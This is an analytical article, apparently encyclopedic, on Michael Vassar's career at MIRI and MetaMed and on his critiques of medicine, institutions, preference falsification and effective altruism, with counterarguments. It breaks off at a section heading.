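# Michael Vassar's criticism of the rationalist, effective altruist and AI safety institutions

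## Vassar's career and early criticism of medicine and science, 2009 to 2015

Michael Vassar is an American entrepreneur and futurist who led the Singularity Institute, one of the first organisations devoted to the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, and later criticised the institutions that grew up around it. According to the biographical note to Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *Preference Falsification and Postmodernism* (2021), he was the institute's president from 2009 to 2012, then worked in business consulting, and had more recently been investing his own money. Most of his views are recorded only in interviews, talks and other people's accounts of conversations.

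Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, at the age of twenty. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Sam Frank, who spent months among its people for his 2015 Harper's article *Come With Us If You Want to Live*, reports that Yudkowsky at first hoped to hasten superhuman AI. The later aim was to work out how to give such a machine human values before somebody built one without them. In 2006 Yudkowsky began a long series of essays on cognitive bias, probability and AI, which became the core of a website, LessWrong, in 2009. The people who gathered there to reason better, many of them worried about AI, are known as the rationalist community. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit close to MIRI, taught the same habits of thought in multi-day workshops.

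Effective altruism (EA) refers to a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose how to do the most good, and to the organisations built on it. Vassar claimed in 2025 that rationalists created EA. "Post-rationalist" is a loose label for people who came out of the rationalist community and rejected part of its outlook.

### President of MIRI

Vassar came to MIRI from outside AI research. According to Frank, he went to college at seventeen, worked as an actuary, as a teacher, in nanotechnology and in the Peace Corps, and founded a music-licensing start-up. MIRI was small when he worked there. Its annual revenue first passed $1 million in 2012, the year he left.

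The Singularity Institute's description of a talk that Vassar gave to philanthropists in December 2010 lists its work as an annual conference, a programme for visiting fellows whom it hoped to steer towards the subject, and research fellows working on topics from human rationality to the foundations of AI. Much of this work was bringing people together and recruiting them. *(Some) Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010) gives the programme of that year's conference, the Singularity Summit, which includes talks by Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010. Big Think's *Singularity Summit 2010* quotes Vassar's pitch for the subject, that either robots will kill you and everyone you love or you will live forever.

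The 2009 Summit in New York included a panel on the future of scientific method (The New Atlantis, 2009). Vassar took up the subject in a talk at Google in July 2010. In the abstract of *What is Science?*, Vassar (2010) asks whether science and rationality are the same thing, and distinguishes two ways of knowing: the analytic method of the Enlightenment and the synthetic method of Romanticism and of older scholarship. Vassar argued that people should use the two together, but that their practitioners had been at war since Rousseau and Marx, with "disastrous consequences". Vassar used Darwin's theory of evolution to show how each method shapes scientific practice. This complaint about intellectual history would be hard to test, but Vassar's criticism of medicine was more concrete.

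### The argument behind MetaMed

Vassar left MIRI early in 2012 to found MetaMed, a company that sold patients a personal review of the medical research on their condition. It formally started that August with $500,000 from the investor Peter Thiel, who also funded MIRI. The Next Web's *Peter Thiel-backed MetaMed thinks you should have your own on-demand medical research* (2013) covered the public launch on 1 March 2013. MetaMed's staff page, *Our scientists, doctors & researchers* (2013), lists Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as chairman; Zvi Mowshowitz, a former champion of the card game Magic: The Gathering, as chief executive; and Vassar as chief science officer. Several of the staff had learned to argue on LessWrong.

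The idea for MetaMed dated from Vassar's time at MIRI, while Steve Jobs was ill with pancreatic cancer. In a March 2013 interview, VentureBeat's *Peter Thiel backed MetaMed brings personalized health care to the 1 percent*, Vassar described imagining that Jobs had called together Nobel laureates and physicians from around the world to work on his case, and MetaMed was an attempt to sell that kind of service.

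MetaMed argued that hundreds of billions of dollars had gone into medical research but that doctors used very little of it, because one person can only know so much and has little time for each patient (Deanna Pogorelc, *MetaMed Offers You a Team of Expert Research Physicians*, July 2013). Vassar told VentureBeat that doctors miss over 30 percent of fatal illnesses, that a primary care visit averages 11 minutes, as it did in the 1930s, and that cancer death rates had fallen by less than 5 percent in forty years.

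More reading time would not have been enough, because much of the literature was unreliable. The company's announcement on LessWrong, *MetaMed: Evidence-Based Healthcare* (2013), opened with a list of complaints, including that only 20.9 percent of the published results a drug company tried to reproduce for its own development work held up fully, and that authors could get whatever p-value they liked (the p-value is the usual measure of how surprising a result would be if the treatment did nothing). It later claimed that 90 percent of preclinical cancer studies had failed to replicate. These replication figures are alarming, but they concern laboratory work that comes before trials in patients, so they are much weaker evidence about the drugs doctors prescribe.

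Sorting good studies from bad takes statistics, and the announcement's best-known claim was that 85 percent of doctors could not solve a simple Bayesian word problem. Solving one means working out how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. Suppose 10 people in every 1,000 have a disease. A test detects 8 of those 10 and gives a false alarm for 99 of the 990 who are healthy. Of the 107 people who test positive, 8 are ill, so someone who tests positive has about a 7.5 percent chance of being ill. A doctor who believes the tempting answer, 80 percent, will frighten and treat a lot of healthy people. Vassar himself said that doctors usually lack a statistical background and so cannot "distinguish between popular hypotheses in the medical field".

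Vassar's explanations in 2013 for why nobody inside medicine had fixed this are thin. He told VentureBeat that good doctors are the ones who feel their residency forced them to "violate" the principles they learned in medical school, which puts the blame on training. He told Pogorelc that business has basic principles for making decisions and health care somehow ignores them, and called it "so odd" that the opportunity was "just lying around". As for journals, MetaMed's researchers checked each literature for funding bias, where results favour whoever paid for the study, and for publication bias, where positive results are published and negative ones aren't.

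Vassar explains the mechanism more fully in an undated comment, possibly written after MetaMed, on the LessWrong page *All of michael_vassar2's Comments + Replies*. He argues that more competition produces better results in an Amazon warehouse, where people have little intrinsic motivation and cheating is unlikely to work. In creating knowledge, and even more in evaluating it, he thinks people are fairly well motivated to begin with and cheating is easy, so competition pushes out the necessary work. If he is right, more competition for jobs and grants makes the literature worse, and the people who win them are the ones who would have to correct it. This would explain the replication failures, but so would small samples and honest mistakes, and the figures MetaMed cited don't distinguish between these explanations.

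MetaMed's remedy was to put people who understood statistics on one patient's problem for a couple of weeks. A client first talked to a case manager. The company then collected the medical records, worked out with the client which questions were worth asking, searched the literature, and wrote a report of about ten pages for patient and doctor to read together. MetaMed might suggest a genetic or blood test, or design an experiment for a very complex patient. According to the LessWrong announcement, it would also refer clients to a cooperative doctor who could act on its findings.

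The company took a few striking cases as its model. One was a woman who lost a fingertip, heard from the hospital that nothing could be done, and read until she found a researcher whose regenerative therapy grew it back. Sarah Constantin, a member of the founding team, names others in a later retrospective (Constantin, in *Personalized Medicine For Real*): the physicist Leo Szilard, who designed the radiation treatment for his own bladder cancer, and the computer scientist Matt Might, who analysed his son's genome to find a treatment for a rare disorder. These cases show that an outsider can sometimes beat the standard advice, but not how often, because patients who read just as hard and found nothing don't become famous.

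Vassar was still confident. He told VentureBeat that it seemed "very possible" to add 10 or 20 years of healthy life for someone who gathered all the relevant data, but the interview contains no evidence for that figure. He wanted to "humiliate" the medical system by selling something that worked better. He told Frank that saving lives was real but secondary to signaling that reason works: "It's not really about medicine." Since Vassar presented the company as a demonstration of a more general point, it is fair to judge it as one.

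LessWrong readers objected at once. One pointed out that nobody had shown, by the standards of evidence-based medicine, that doctors who keep up with the literature get better results for their patients. The same reader noted that LessWrong had no good evidence that its essays made anyone more rational. Another thought that medicine's existing mix of intuition and evidence might reflect how well each one works. These are good objections, because MetaMed had an advantage only if reading studies carefully leads to better health.

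MetaMed's prices also limited who could benefit. At launch a report started at $5,000, and VentureBeat gave hourly rates of about $400 for a doctor and $200 for a senior researcher. Frank reports far higher prices, from $25,000 for a literature review to a few hundred thousand dollars for a personalised study. Asked whether MetaMed would share its findings, Vassar was open to discussing it but said the company was not in the business of "awareness raising". If the trouble with medicine is that knowledge fails to reach patients, a private report for one rich patient does little to fix it.

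### What became of MetaMed

MetaMed closed in 2015. People who worked there have given two quite different explanations.

One insider blamed what customers wanted. Well over a hundred people told the company they believed it had, or could find, information that might save their lives, but most of them bought nothing. Those who did buy usually chose a project too small for their problem and haggled to make it smaller. The staff took more than a year and over forty cases to realise that clients were judging reports by whether they looked expensive. One seriously ill client showed them an example of what he or she had hoped for, a colourful, well-designed packet that was completely out of date. So the company put more and more effort into attractive layouts and grey-haired doctors who spoke with authority, hoping to get the actual research through along with them. The insider concluded that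 people buy a symbol of care instead of care itself. By the same account, Vassar speculated that this pattern had taken over giant sections of the economy, so that many or even most products are mainly symbols of themselves and only secondarily useful, if at all.

The idea is interesting and anticipates Vassar's later theories, but it is also a rather convenient way for the seller to explain MetaMed's failure. It is easy to tell an enthusiastic founder that you believe in the product, and declining to pay for it may be the more honest answer. The insider concedes that most people who heard the pitch rejected it, usually quickly, and that nobody will know for sure whether the research was as good as the team thought.

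Constantin instead writes that MetaMed went after too many problems at once and made many mistakes through inexperience. Part of its sales pitch was choosing treatments for common diseases by a patient's genes, but this turned out to have little use, because in most cases nobody knows enough, and where the genes do matter, doctors often run the test already. Automated diagnosis stalled because the answer depended on how somebody framed the problem, so the expert systems Constantin tried to build needed an impractical amount of human labour up front.

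The founders had expected to help patients whose doctors had failed them. Constantin's most damaging claim is that they never saw a clear case of a doctor giving an obviously wrong treatment, except where money trouble had forced a patient into substandard care. She now thinks that doctors don't often make such plain, unforced errors, and that hospitals had already adopted many of the cheap improvements, such as checklists, that reformers had called for.

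Part of the original argument held up. Constantin thinks the team was "pretty successful" at finding places where standard care lagged behind the evidence, as Vassar had said it did. Her clearest example is phantom limb pain. A mirror that creates the illusion of the missing limb can relieve it, and quite a few randomised trials have confirmed this, but it is still not standard treatment. She also cites higher doses of allopurinol for gout and brighter lamps for seasonal depression. These examples come from her reading of the literature, not from outcomes that MetaMed measured in its clients. She concedes that finding such gaps one client at a time is hard to scale.

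She also regrets how little expertise in biology and medicine the team had. She was embarrassed to be a layman, so she was too reluctant to approach prominent biologists and doctors, and only later learned that experts work with laymen all the time. This counts against the strong form of Vassar's claim, because skill with statistics was useful for spotting errors in a literature but did not replace knowing the subject.

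### The position by 2015

Vassar still seems to have been as critical of established institutions as before. In a February interview, Big Think's *Better-Than-Human AI Would Undoubtedly Eradicate Us, with Michael Vassar* (2015), he used AI as an example to make his general case against them.

Vassar argued that an AI pursuing a goal will arrange the world to suit that goal, and that a powerful enough AI will leave out human values unless its builders have taken great care to make the goal match them. He told Big Think that no one could "intelligently, honestly, and reasonably" be uncertain about this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had understood the basic concern twenty years earlier, and ten years after that the argument was, in Vassar's view, complete enough to persuade anyone willing to listen. Yet Bostrom had to spend another decade becoming director of a prestigious institute and writing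 a rigorous book, *Superintelligence*, before even a small number of people came to agree. Vassar concluded that prestige had persuaded them, and that if the world's institutions cannot reach an easy conclusion without it, they have no hope with harder questions, such as the risks from biotechnology or the economy. He called these institutions "compellingly not qualified" to think about AI risk, and said that building institutions able to digest both argument and evidence was, in the long run, humanity's highest priority.

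Vassar's argument depends on the AI argument being easy. Frank, writing at the same time, found no consensus among people who study AI that an intelligence explosion was even possible. Even someone who takes the danger very seriously can think that a competent person could have honestly doubted the AI argument's premises in 2015. If so, institutions' slowness to agree is poor evidence that they can't think. Vassar's point about prestige is stronger, because it requires only that people responded differently to the same argument once a famous institute backed it.

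Vassar spoke to Big Think about institutions that did not exist yet, and in the summer of 2013 he was more specific with Frank about who might build them. He said that about "one person in three thousand" still has a set of skills that people imagine everyone has and cynics imagine a tenth of the population has. He expected a "fairly total cultural transition" between roughly 2020 and 2035, in which the old institutions would break down or change hands, and he wanted the people who inherited them to have kept the habits of argument and reason. Gesturing at the hotel where CFAR was holding its workshop, he said that people in there changed their minds and their behaviour because of what they heard, which "never happens anywhere else".

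Other observers of the group were less sure. A Google scientist attending the workshop asked Frank whether any effective, rational people would be there. Frank found the group's outlook elitist and unimaginative. The blogger Topher Hallquist accused the rationalists of "crackpot tendencies" and of opposing scientific rationality. Scott Alexander objected in *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality*, on Slate Star Codex, that most of the charges concerned Yudkowsky's personal beliefs and not the community's.

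At this point Vassar believed that established institutions were bad at finding the truth and that a small group outside them could do better. He kept the first belief, and within a few years he was applying it to MIRI, CFAR and effective altruism.

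## Vassar's 2021 theory of why people and institutions avoid the truth

In 2013 and 2015 Vassar mostly described what established institutions got wrong. By February 2021 he had a general theory of why, which he gave in its fullest recorded form in an interview with Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking. The theory is mainly psychological. Vassar thinks most adults have stopped treating what they say as true or false, and that they feel a duty to stop other people from finding things out whenever a conflict is involved.

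### Preference falsification

The theory starts from preference falsification, the economist Timur Kuran's term for publicly professing beliefs or wants that one does not hold. Vassar said that an American who called Marxist-Leninist theory sound in the McCarthy era would have got into trouble, as would a Soviet citizen who called Ricardo's economics sound. When power shifts far enough, people change their position together and claim to have held the new one all along. Vassar also retold a Chinese story in which an ambitious adviser brings a deer into court, praises it as a horse, and kills everyone who doesn't join in. The lie works as a test of loyalty because everyone can see that the animal is a deer.

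Kuran's term covers what people say, and Vassar adds a claim about what they notice. He argues that people who have to keep professing something false have a reason to trust their senses and feelings a little less, expect less, and feel that some subjects are best left alone. The subject they avoid most is power, especially how it gives people false beliefs. If this is right, falsification makes itself harder to detect, because the people who would have to notice it have learned not to look.

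Asked how common falsification is, Vassar cited figures from the essayist Paul Graham, in which 84 percent of Americans in the McCarthy era said they felt free to speak their minds, against 60 percent today. The share who did not feel free therefore rose from 16 to 40 percent, and Vassar concluded that falsification is perhaps two to three times as common as it was then. He called the survey question terrible and the polling methods probably terrible too, but thought the comparison still meant something because they were terrible in similar ways both times. This defence is weak, because someone who keeps quiet isn't professing anything false, so the question doesn't measure falsification. And if people misreport their views under pressure, frightened people in the 1950s had a good reason to tell a stranger that they felt free.

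Vassar blamed the job market. By 2000, he said, almost everyone who earned more than the median had to falsify constantly to keep their job, unless they had a very specific skill that others could verify, like a top surgeon's. That is plausible for work whose results are hard to measure, where a good review depends on the reviewer's goodwill. But Vassar gave no figures on how often employees say things they don't believe. His only statistic, that corporate profits in 2019 roughly equalled the total income of the poorer half of the population, doesn't bear on the question.

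He also distinguished a weak form of falsification from a strong one. In the weak form, people discount their senses and feelings but still trust their memories and care whether their beliefs fit together. In the strong form, they exaggerate their feelings and stop caring about coherence. When they describe a holiday, for example, they make up a story inspired by the real one but not constrained by it. In the extreme case a person "ceases to have beliefs" in the usual sense, and Vassar thinks this is what normal behaviour is.

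### Mistake theory and conflict theory

Vassar connects this to two outlooks he took from Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex. A mistake theorist thinks bad outcomes come mainly from error, so people can improve their society by debating how to run it. A conflict theorist thinks they come mainly from opposed interests, so debate settles little. Alexander meant these as ends of a spectrum, like introvert and extravert, and admits in the blog's *Highlights From The Comments On Conflict Vs. Mistake* (2018) that he drew caricatures of both. In an essay featured on the SSC Podcast, he calls simple versions of conflict theory clearly wrong, but adds that this doesn't make simple versions of mistake theory right.

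Vassar distinguishes people who see a lot of conflict in the world alongside the mistakes from people who see so much conflict that "the whole concept of a mistake is a mistake". He equates the two outlooks with believing that the world is just or unjust. He means procedural justice, which is whether institutions generally follow their own rules. Being born with few abilities is, in his terms, unfair but not unjust.

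The theory is inconsistent about intention. Vassar first told Greenberg that believing in an unjust world means thinking that courts are trying to be unjust, but a little later he said that intention doesn't matter and only the procedures do. These claims are very different, since a badly designed procedure can produce injustice that nobody wants.

In Vassar's account, most people are conflict theorists. They think of themselves as on almost everyone's side, know they behave unjustly, and live with the shame. Mistake theorists are a sizable minority in America and especially common among engineers, and Vassar thinks they are very easily manipulated. They know manipulation exists, but they don't practise it and have little idea how it works. They also assume that other people's statements are attempts to describe the world, so they are liable to answer a threat as if it were an argument.

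Vassar doesn't advise Greenberg and Alexander to give up mistake theory. He ranked them as about one in a million for their commitment to it, and said the extreme version is much better than the partial one because people who hold the extreme version keep trusting their own minds.

### The double bind and "postmodernism"

Vassar says that everyone is born a mistake theorist and that experiencing injustice changes them. In his account, people who see institutions break their own rules lose some of their trust in their feelings, senses and memory, which makes them easier to manoeuvre into a double bind. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson used the term in the 1950s for facing contradictory demands while being unable to point out the contradiction, and proposed it as a cause of schizophrenia. Vassar used it for a situation in which people cannot meet their obligations and cannot tell anyone what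 is happening without getting into deeper trouble, though he suspected that his version distorted Bateson's theory. For example, an employee is in a mild double bind if their manager demands both honest reports and good news, and they would look disloyal for saying that the two conflict.

The people around someone in this position pretend not to understand, even when the complaint is straightforward. Telling the truth has stopped working, so the person learns to use words for their effect. According to Vassar, this is how somebody becomes a "postmodernist", his other name for a thorough conflict theorist. He applies the term to far more people than the members of the academic movement.

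Postmodernism in this sense begins with the idea that other people can make you wrong by a mixture of lying and threatening, with no clear line between the two. People then use statements to influence each other rather than to describe the world. For example, a manager might announce that everyone believes in the new project. The claim may be false, but the manager is telling the staff what to say and hinting at what will happen if they don't. Vassar compared such speech to the output of GPT-3, a language model that continues a text with likely words. He said that someone writing a postmodernist paper aims at the "central tendency" of papers by people with the same academic lineage and affiliation, and mixes in a few new thoughts.

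Vassar still thinks the papers are worth reading, because they explain how power works among people who only half believe what they say. Greenberg found them more like poetry. Vassar had sent him the most straightforward postmodernist text he had ever seen, and Greenberg could not work out what there was to discuss. Vassar thought this was because Greenberg could not stop assuming that things are mostly just, but Greenberg would have been equally lost if the text were simply obscure.

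Vassar's most extreme claim was that regular people never do what Greenberg calls thinking. Greenberg said this sounded very implausible and asked to be convinced, and Vassar replied that he probably couldn't do it in the time left. Everyday life is strong evidence against the claim, since people who repeat their employer's slogans also plan journeys and notice when a bill is wrong. It is much more plausible that people stop reasoning about subjects where reasoning would disadvantage them, and most of the theory depends only on this weaker claim.

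### "My IRB Nightmare"

Vassar's main example comes from Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *My IRB Nightmare* (2017). As a trainee psychiatrist, Alexander saw colleagues diagnosing bipolar disorder with a questionnaire, although the study behind it said in big letters that it was only for screening. He planned to test the questionnaire by giving it to new inpatients and checking how often it agreed with the diagnosis of an experienced doctor, Dr W. He expected to have a hundred results in three months.

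Alexander needed permission from the hospital's institutional review board (IRB), the committee that checks the ethics of research on people. The short version of the application was 22 pages long. The board wanted the study's name on the consent form, although telling patients that it concerned bipolar disorder would have biased their answers. It also wanted signatures in pen, but the hospital didn't let psychiatric patients have pens. Alexander had to record the results in code, then keep the key in the same binder. Later the board ruled that he and Dr W needed another consent form to look at diagnoses they had made themselves. After two years they had about 70 results. Then an auditor found 27 infractions, and they gave up. Their colleagues went on using the questionnaire without objection from anyone.

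Alexander blames bureaucracy. He writes that the hospital's research department did everything it could within its legal constraints, and that such rules mostly hurt small researchers, because a drug company can hire clerks to fill in the forms.

Vassar sees "somewhat spontaneous large-scale coordination" to prevent the study. He doesn't claim anyone met to plan it, and thinks most staff tried to believe they were keeping Alexander out of trouble. But the study threatened to expose what Vassar considers very serious crimes. Doctors were misusing the questionnaire to diagnose people, and a diagnosis can lead to forced medication and confinement. He said the system looked as if it had been designed on the fly to stop Alexander in particular, and that the hospital had hired unlicensed reviewers to keep up appearances.

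The account on Slate Star Codex doesn't support these details. Managers in the national hospital system had ordered an audit of every study in the hospital. The auditor apologised, said that 27 infractions was a pretty good number for a study of that size, and had no intention of shutting it down. The claim about unlicensed reviewers seems to come from the fact that the woman who made everybody take the ethics training hadn't taken it herself. She was the researchers' liaison with the board, not a reviewer, and the auditor listed her missing training among the infractions, which someone covering up problems would be unlikely to do. Alexander suggests that the questionnaire leads doctors to prescribe strong drugs needlessly, but he doesn't say that anyone confined a patient because of it.

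The story is also weak evidence for either reading. Alexander explains in his opening note, reproduced in Slate Star Codex Abridged's *My IRB Nightmare* (2017), that he pieced the story together from memory and was deliberately vague in places.

Vassar's argument about the questionnaire is better than his argument about the board. He argues that using a test for diagnosis when its instructions say not to isn't a mistake in any natural sense of the word. He compared this with the Holocaust, which officials also carried out through bureaucratic routine while taking care not to look at what they were doing. The comparison is far out of proportion, but he is right that "bureaucracy" doesn't excuse a doctor who ignores a printed warning. It doesn't follow that anybody blocked the study to protect that doctor.

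If boards obstructed research because it threatened the hospital, they would let harmless studies through, but often they don't. A Canadian emergency doctor quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Highlights From The Comments On My IRB Nightmare* (2017) met the same obstacles when a trainee wanted to monitor the breathing of patients with lung disease during their treatment. Alexander's later blog, Astral Codex Ten, describes a 2009 study in which Rob Knight swabbed people's skin and mouths to see how bacteria travel, and the board worried that he would give his subjects AIDS. *My IRB Nightmare* also reached a statistics blog, where *yet another irb horror story* (2018) describes often helpful and well-meaning people in a system that forbids whatever it doesn't expressly allow. People tell these stories because they are bad cases, so they don't show how boards usually behave, but they do show that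 a board will obstruct a study that threatens nobody. Vassar could reply that boards fear all inquiry, but then he would have to give up the claim that Alexander's board was targeting him.

The explanation that best fits the evidence came from readers of the original essay, and it doesn't assume that anyone is stupid or coordinating. A reviewer who approves a study that goes wrong gets the blame, while one who blocks a good study faces no penalty. This is self-interest, so it isn't pure mistake theory, but it predicts that reviewers will make trouble for studies that swab for bacteria as well as for those that raise awkward questions about diagnosis.

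A proper test would compare studies that carry the same risk to patients but differ in how much they could embarrass the hospital. If the potentially embarrassing studies took longer and met more objections, that would support Vassar's theory. Internal emails might also show whether the board's demands grew once it understood the study's purpose. The data for the comparison probably don't exist. Simon Whitney, who wrote a book on ethics review, points out in a comment on Astral Codex Ten that no national database records even how many proposed experiments boards rejected as abusive.

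### What could count against the theory

Greenberg said listeners might object that they don't feel they are falsifying anything. Vassar answered that people who think the world is unjust do feel it, but won't say so unless they are psychologically very abnormal. He said mistake theorists falsify their preferences much less and mostly weaken them instead, until they hardly care whether a steak is good or bad. Nothing people say about themselves can count against this theory, because an admission of falsifying would confirm it and a denial would mean the person is either hiding something or a mistake theorist.

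Weakened preferences are also hard to check. Vassar's example was the libertarian journalist John Stossel, who claims that people can't tell expensive wine from cheap. Greenberg once served people wines without telling them the prices, and recalled a slightly negative correlation between price and enjoyment. Vassar and Greenberg both thought that training makes a big difference. An untrained drinker who doesn't care about wine may just not taste much.

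Vassar treated a disagreement about Google in a similar way. Greenberg suggested that the company's many failed projects were normal, because most new ventures fail and a few succeed hugely. Vassar replied that this answer assumes nobody will do a rough calculation with Google's resources, and that people copy it from one another. He offered no calculation himself, but in the same exchange he made the most testable claim in the interview, that Google could lose at least 90 percent of its engineers with no real effect on its output.

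Other parts of the theory are testable too. If people falsify their beliefs, their anonymous answers should differ from their signed ones, especially where honesty could get them fired. After a change of power, records of what they used to say should contradict what they claim always to have believed. Vassar offered no evidence of this kind. A clear gap between anonymous and signed answers would support Kuran's account but count against the strong form of Vassar's theory, because people without beliefs would have none to reveal anonymously.

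LessWrong users argued about Vassar's ideas later in 2021, in the comments on *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, a post by the former MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. One commenter, who had read a summary of the interview, thought that a sense of hidden danger helped the ideas spread without making them truer. Another warned that this style of thinking produces views that are internally consistent and self-reinforcing but don't follow the facts, and advised checking whether the supporting facts are scant or cherry-picked. Vassar's use of Alexander's essay does badly on that check.

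A former associate of Vassar's, who still considered many of his ideas correct, wrote that mistake theory works better in practice, because even when people argue in bad faith, one can work out what their argument would be and learn from it. This is good advice, and one can follow it while also asking, as Vassar would, why the person is saying it.

Vassar's examples in the interview are a hospital, the courts, Google and Nazi Germany. He does not mention MIRI, CFAR or effective altruism, so applying the theory to them is an inference from what he and others said elsewhere. In the comments on *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Alexander reported that Vassar considered MIRI and CFAR corrupt and conformist, no worse than other institutions but more galling because they had had a chance to be better. Alexander admitted that he lacked hard evidence for some of his account, and later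 added that Vassar disagreed with it. A friend of Vassar's wrote in the same comments that they had often discussed how these organisations failed to live up to their stated purposes.

The theory could also apply to these institutions. Outsiders can't readily verify research on the long-term dangers of AI, so by Vassar's reasoning about jobs, the researchers would be under heavy pressure to say what their colleagues want to hear. Vassar didn't make that argument to Greenberg, and it would need evidence from inside the organisations.

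## The charges against effective altruism, MIRI and CFAR up to 2021, and the replies

Most of what is known about Vassar's case against effective altruism comes from other people. In October 2021, LessWrong users were discussing *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Jessica Taylor's account of her time as a MIRI researcher, when somebody asked what Vassar's arguments were. Several commenters gave brief, second-hand answers, and it isn't always clear which views are Vassar's and which are the commenter's own.

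The most common charge is that an organisation isn't doing what it says it does, which can mean three things. The staff may be mistaken, for instance because they misread a study. Their incentives may bias them, so that their errors mostly make the organisation look better even though they believe what they write. Or they may be lying. Donors lose out in each case, but evidence that the staff were mistaken isn't evidence that they lied, and Vassar and his allies often moved from one charge to another.

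### Four arguments against effective altruism

One commenter listed four arguments that Vassar had made. The first was that EA organisations don't do what they say, and that it is hard to get any organisation to do so. As an example, the commenter said that cost-effectiveness estimates, which are calculations of how much good a donation does, were wildly biased because of bad internal procedures. Zack Davis, a programmer who was close to Vassar at the time, gives a harsher version in his memoir, *A Hill of Validity in Defense of Meaning* (2023). He reports that Vassar thought EA used bogus claims about doing the most good to prey on the smartest and most scrupulous people around, which comes close to an accusation of lying. Neither account mentions a particular estimate that Vassar had checked and found wrong.

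Vassar also objected to utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most wellbeing overall. He reportedly said that it isn't a form of ethics and that people still need principles. They could get these from deontology, in which some duties hold whatever the consequences, or from two-level consequentialism, in which people choose rules for their consequences but follow them in daily life. The objection is milder than it sounds, because someone can hold the two-level view and still be a utilitarian. It counts against an altruist who would break a promise whenever they calculated that doing so would increase overall wellbeing, but not against one who gives away a tenth of their income and keeps their word.

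The third argument was that the effects of international charity are hard to predict, because it often passes through several intermediaries in a field that few people understand well. Vassar thought that unless somebody can solve that problem, it makes sense to help people you know more about. At a party in 2015, Davis asked Vassar what to spend a software engineer's salary on, if not EA charities, and the answer, "You," surprised Davis. But the problem does have partial solutions. A good randomised trial of mosquito nets can tell a donor more about strangers than most people know about the effects of helping a friend. Being close to people doesn't guarantee understanding them either. MetaMed dealt directly with its clients and still took more than a year to work out what they wanted.

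Lastly, Vassar argued that it usually does more good in the long run to help in ways that also build people's capacities, including by gathering more information. Many effective altruists would agree, and CFAR was itself an attempt to build capacity. But this argument conflicts with the first one, because it is much harder to measure whether a workshop made people more capable than whether a child slept under a bed net, which leaves more room for the biased estimates Vassar complained about.

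### Moral mazes

Another comment explained the bias with the idea of a moral maze, an organisation whose layers of management reward people for pleasing their superiors more than for doing the stated job. The term comes from the sociologist Robert Jackall's book *Moral Mazes*, and Vassar's former MetaMed colleague Zvi Mowshowitz had written a series of essays about it.

Suppose a field worker finds that half the nets in a village are still in their packets. Her manager would rather report a success, the director wants to reassure a donor, and at each step somebody leaves out a little of the bad news. The figure that reaches the top can be far too good without anyone telling an outright lie.

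The commenter thought several such layers separated the people directing the money from the actual work. GiveWell, which recommends charities partly by their estimated cost per life saved, had supposedly hired ordinary corporate people who behaved as Jackall would predict. On this view, the "effective" in effective altruism just adds another layer of management, and altruists should judge for themselves what works. But a donor who ignores GiveWell still has to rely on the charity's own reports, which come through most of the same layers with one fewer outsider checking them. The commenter also gave little evidence about GiveWell, saying only that Benjamin Hoffman, a former employee, had seen problems in how it produced its reports, and that anyone who wanted the details should ask him.

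The discussion produced two cases in support of Vassar's view. According to one commenter, effective altruists did relatively little effective work during the COVID-19 pandemic, while Vassar looked for the most powerless people who needed help, settled on prisoners, and organised protective equipment for them. Prisoners were a sensible choice, because they couldn't keep their distance from each other or easily buy masks. But the comparison is only an impression, because the commenter didn't say how much equipment arrived or what difference it made, and gave no figures for EA's work on the pandemic.

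The other case was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more infectious or more deadly to study it. Someone who had written a good paper on its dangers spoke at an EA conference, but focused on more general questions and addressed the subject only indirectly. The commenter thought the EA community mostly ignored the problem, funded work less likely to annoy the scientific establishment, and showed almost no interest in learning from this afterwards.

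This is a better example because it resembles the preference falsification Vassar described in 2021, in which people who know about a danger learn not to mention it in public. But the speaker may have thought quiet persuasion would work better than a fight with the scientists who would have to agree to stop. It would help to know whether funders had turned down good proposals for confronting the research, but nobody in the discussion said they had.

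### Hoffman's argument about GiveWell

Hoffman had already made a much more specific argument about GiveWell's numbers. He was an ally of Vassar's, but the argument was his own.

GiveWell has for years put the cost of saving a life through its best charities at a few thousand dollars. Hoffman argued that either two very rich foundations, the Gates Foundation and Good Ventures, were withholding money that could have saved millions of people, or the published figures were "wildly exaggerated" and saving a life costs far more. He singled out GiveWell because it published such figures yet had advised Good Ventures not to fund its top charities fully. According to Hoffman, GiveWell worried that full funding would be an unfair way to save lives. He concluded that donors should treat the estimates as marketing copy, and would do better to spend money on themselves, their friends and concrete projects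 whose results they could see.

The strength of this argument depends on how many people could be saved at the low price. If a round figure of $5,000 per life held for 10 million people a year, saving them all would cost $50 billion a year. A foundation with $50 billion could pay for only one year, and other donors would be needed after that unless the first year's effort had eradicated the diseases. If the price held for only 100,000 people a year, the cost would be $500 million a year, and a foundation with $10 billion could pay it for twenty years even without investment returns. Hoffman's question is hardest to answer in this second case, where the opportunities are real but few, because a single foundation could fund them all without ordinary donors.

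A long reply on LessWrong called this a false dilemma. Good Ventures wasn't hoarding, the critic argued, because it was also paying for work on risks to humanity's survival, which it presumably thought could prevent at least as many deaths. It also couldn't spend everything at once, since it wasn't clear that organisations working on AI risk could absorb a hundred times their current grants. The critic called the choice between unbiased estimates and marketing copy a second false dilemma. GiveWell had never claimed to be free of bias, as far as the critic remembered, and wasn't responsible for other people's exaggerated use of its numbers.

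The critic also accused Hoffman of treating GiveWell, Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy as one organization. By then Elie Hassenfeld ran GiveWell, and Holden Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy, which advised Good Ventures on its grants. Hoffman replied that the critic exaggerated their independence, since GiveWell had published the original explanation for the partial funding under Karnofsky's name. He said a longer series of his essays dealt with many of the other objections.

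The critic is right that the dilemma is false. A foundation might hold back because it prefers another cause, expects better opportunities later, or fears that other donors will stop giving once it pays for everything. Any of these reasons could apply even if GiveWell's estimates were right. To show that the estimates were wrong, Hoffman would have to find an error in them, for example that fewer people used the nets than GiveWell assumed. But he did identify something odd in GiveWell's behaviour, and even the critic said that GiveWell's rationale didn't completely hold up and that it should perhaps have recommended full funding.

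### Bias, fraud and the Leverage concession

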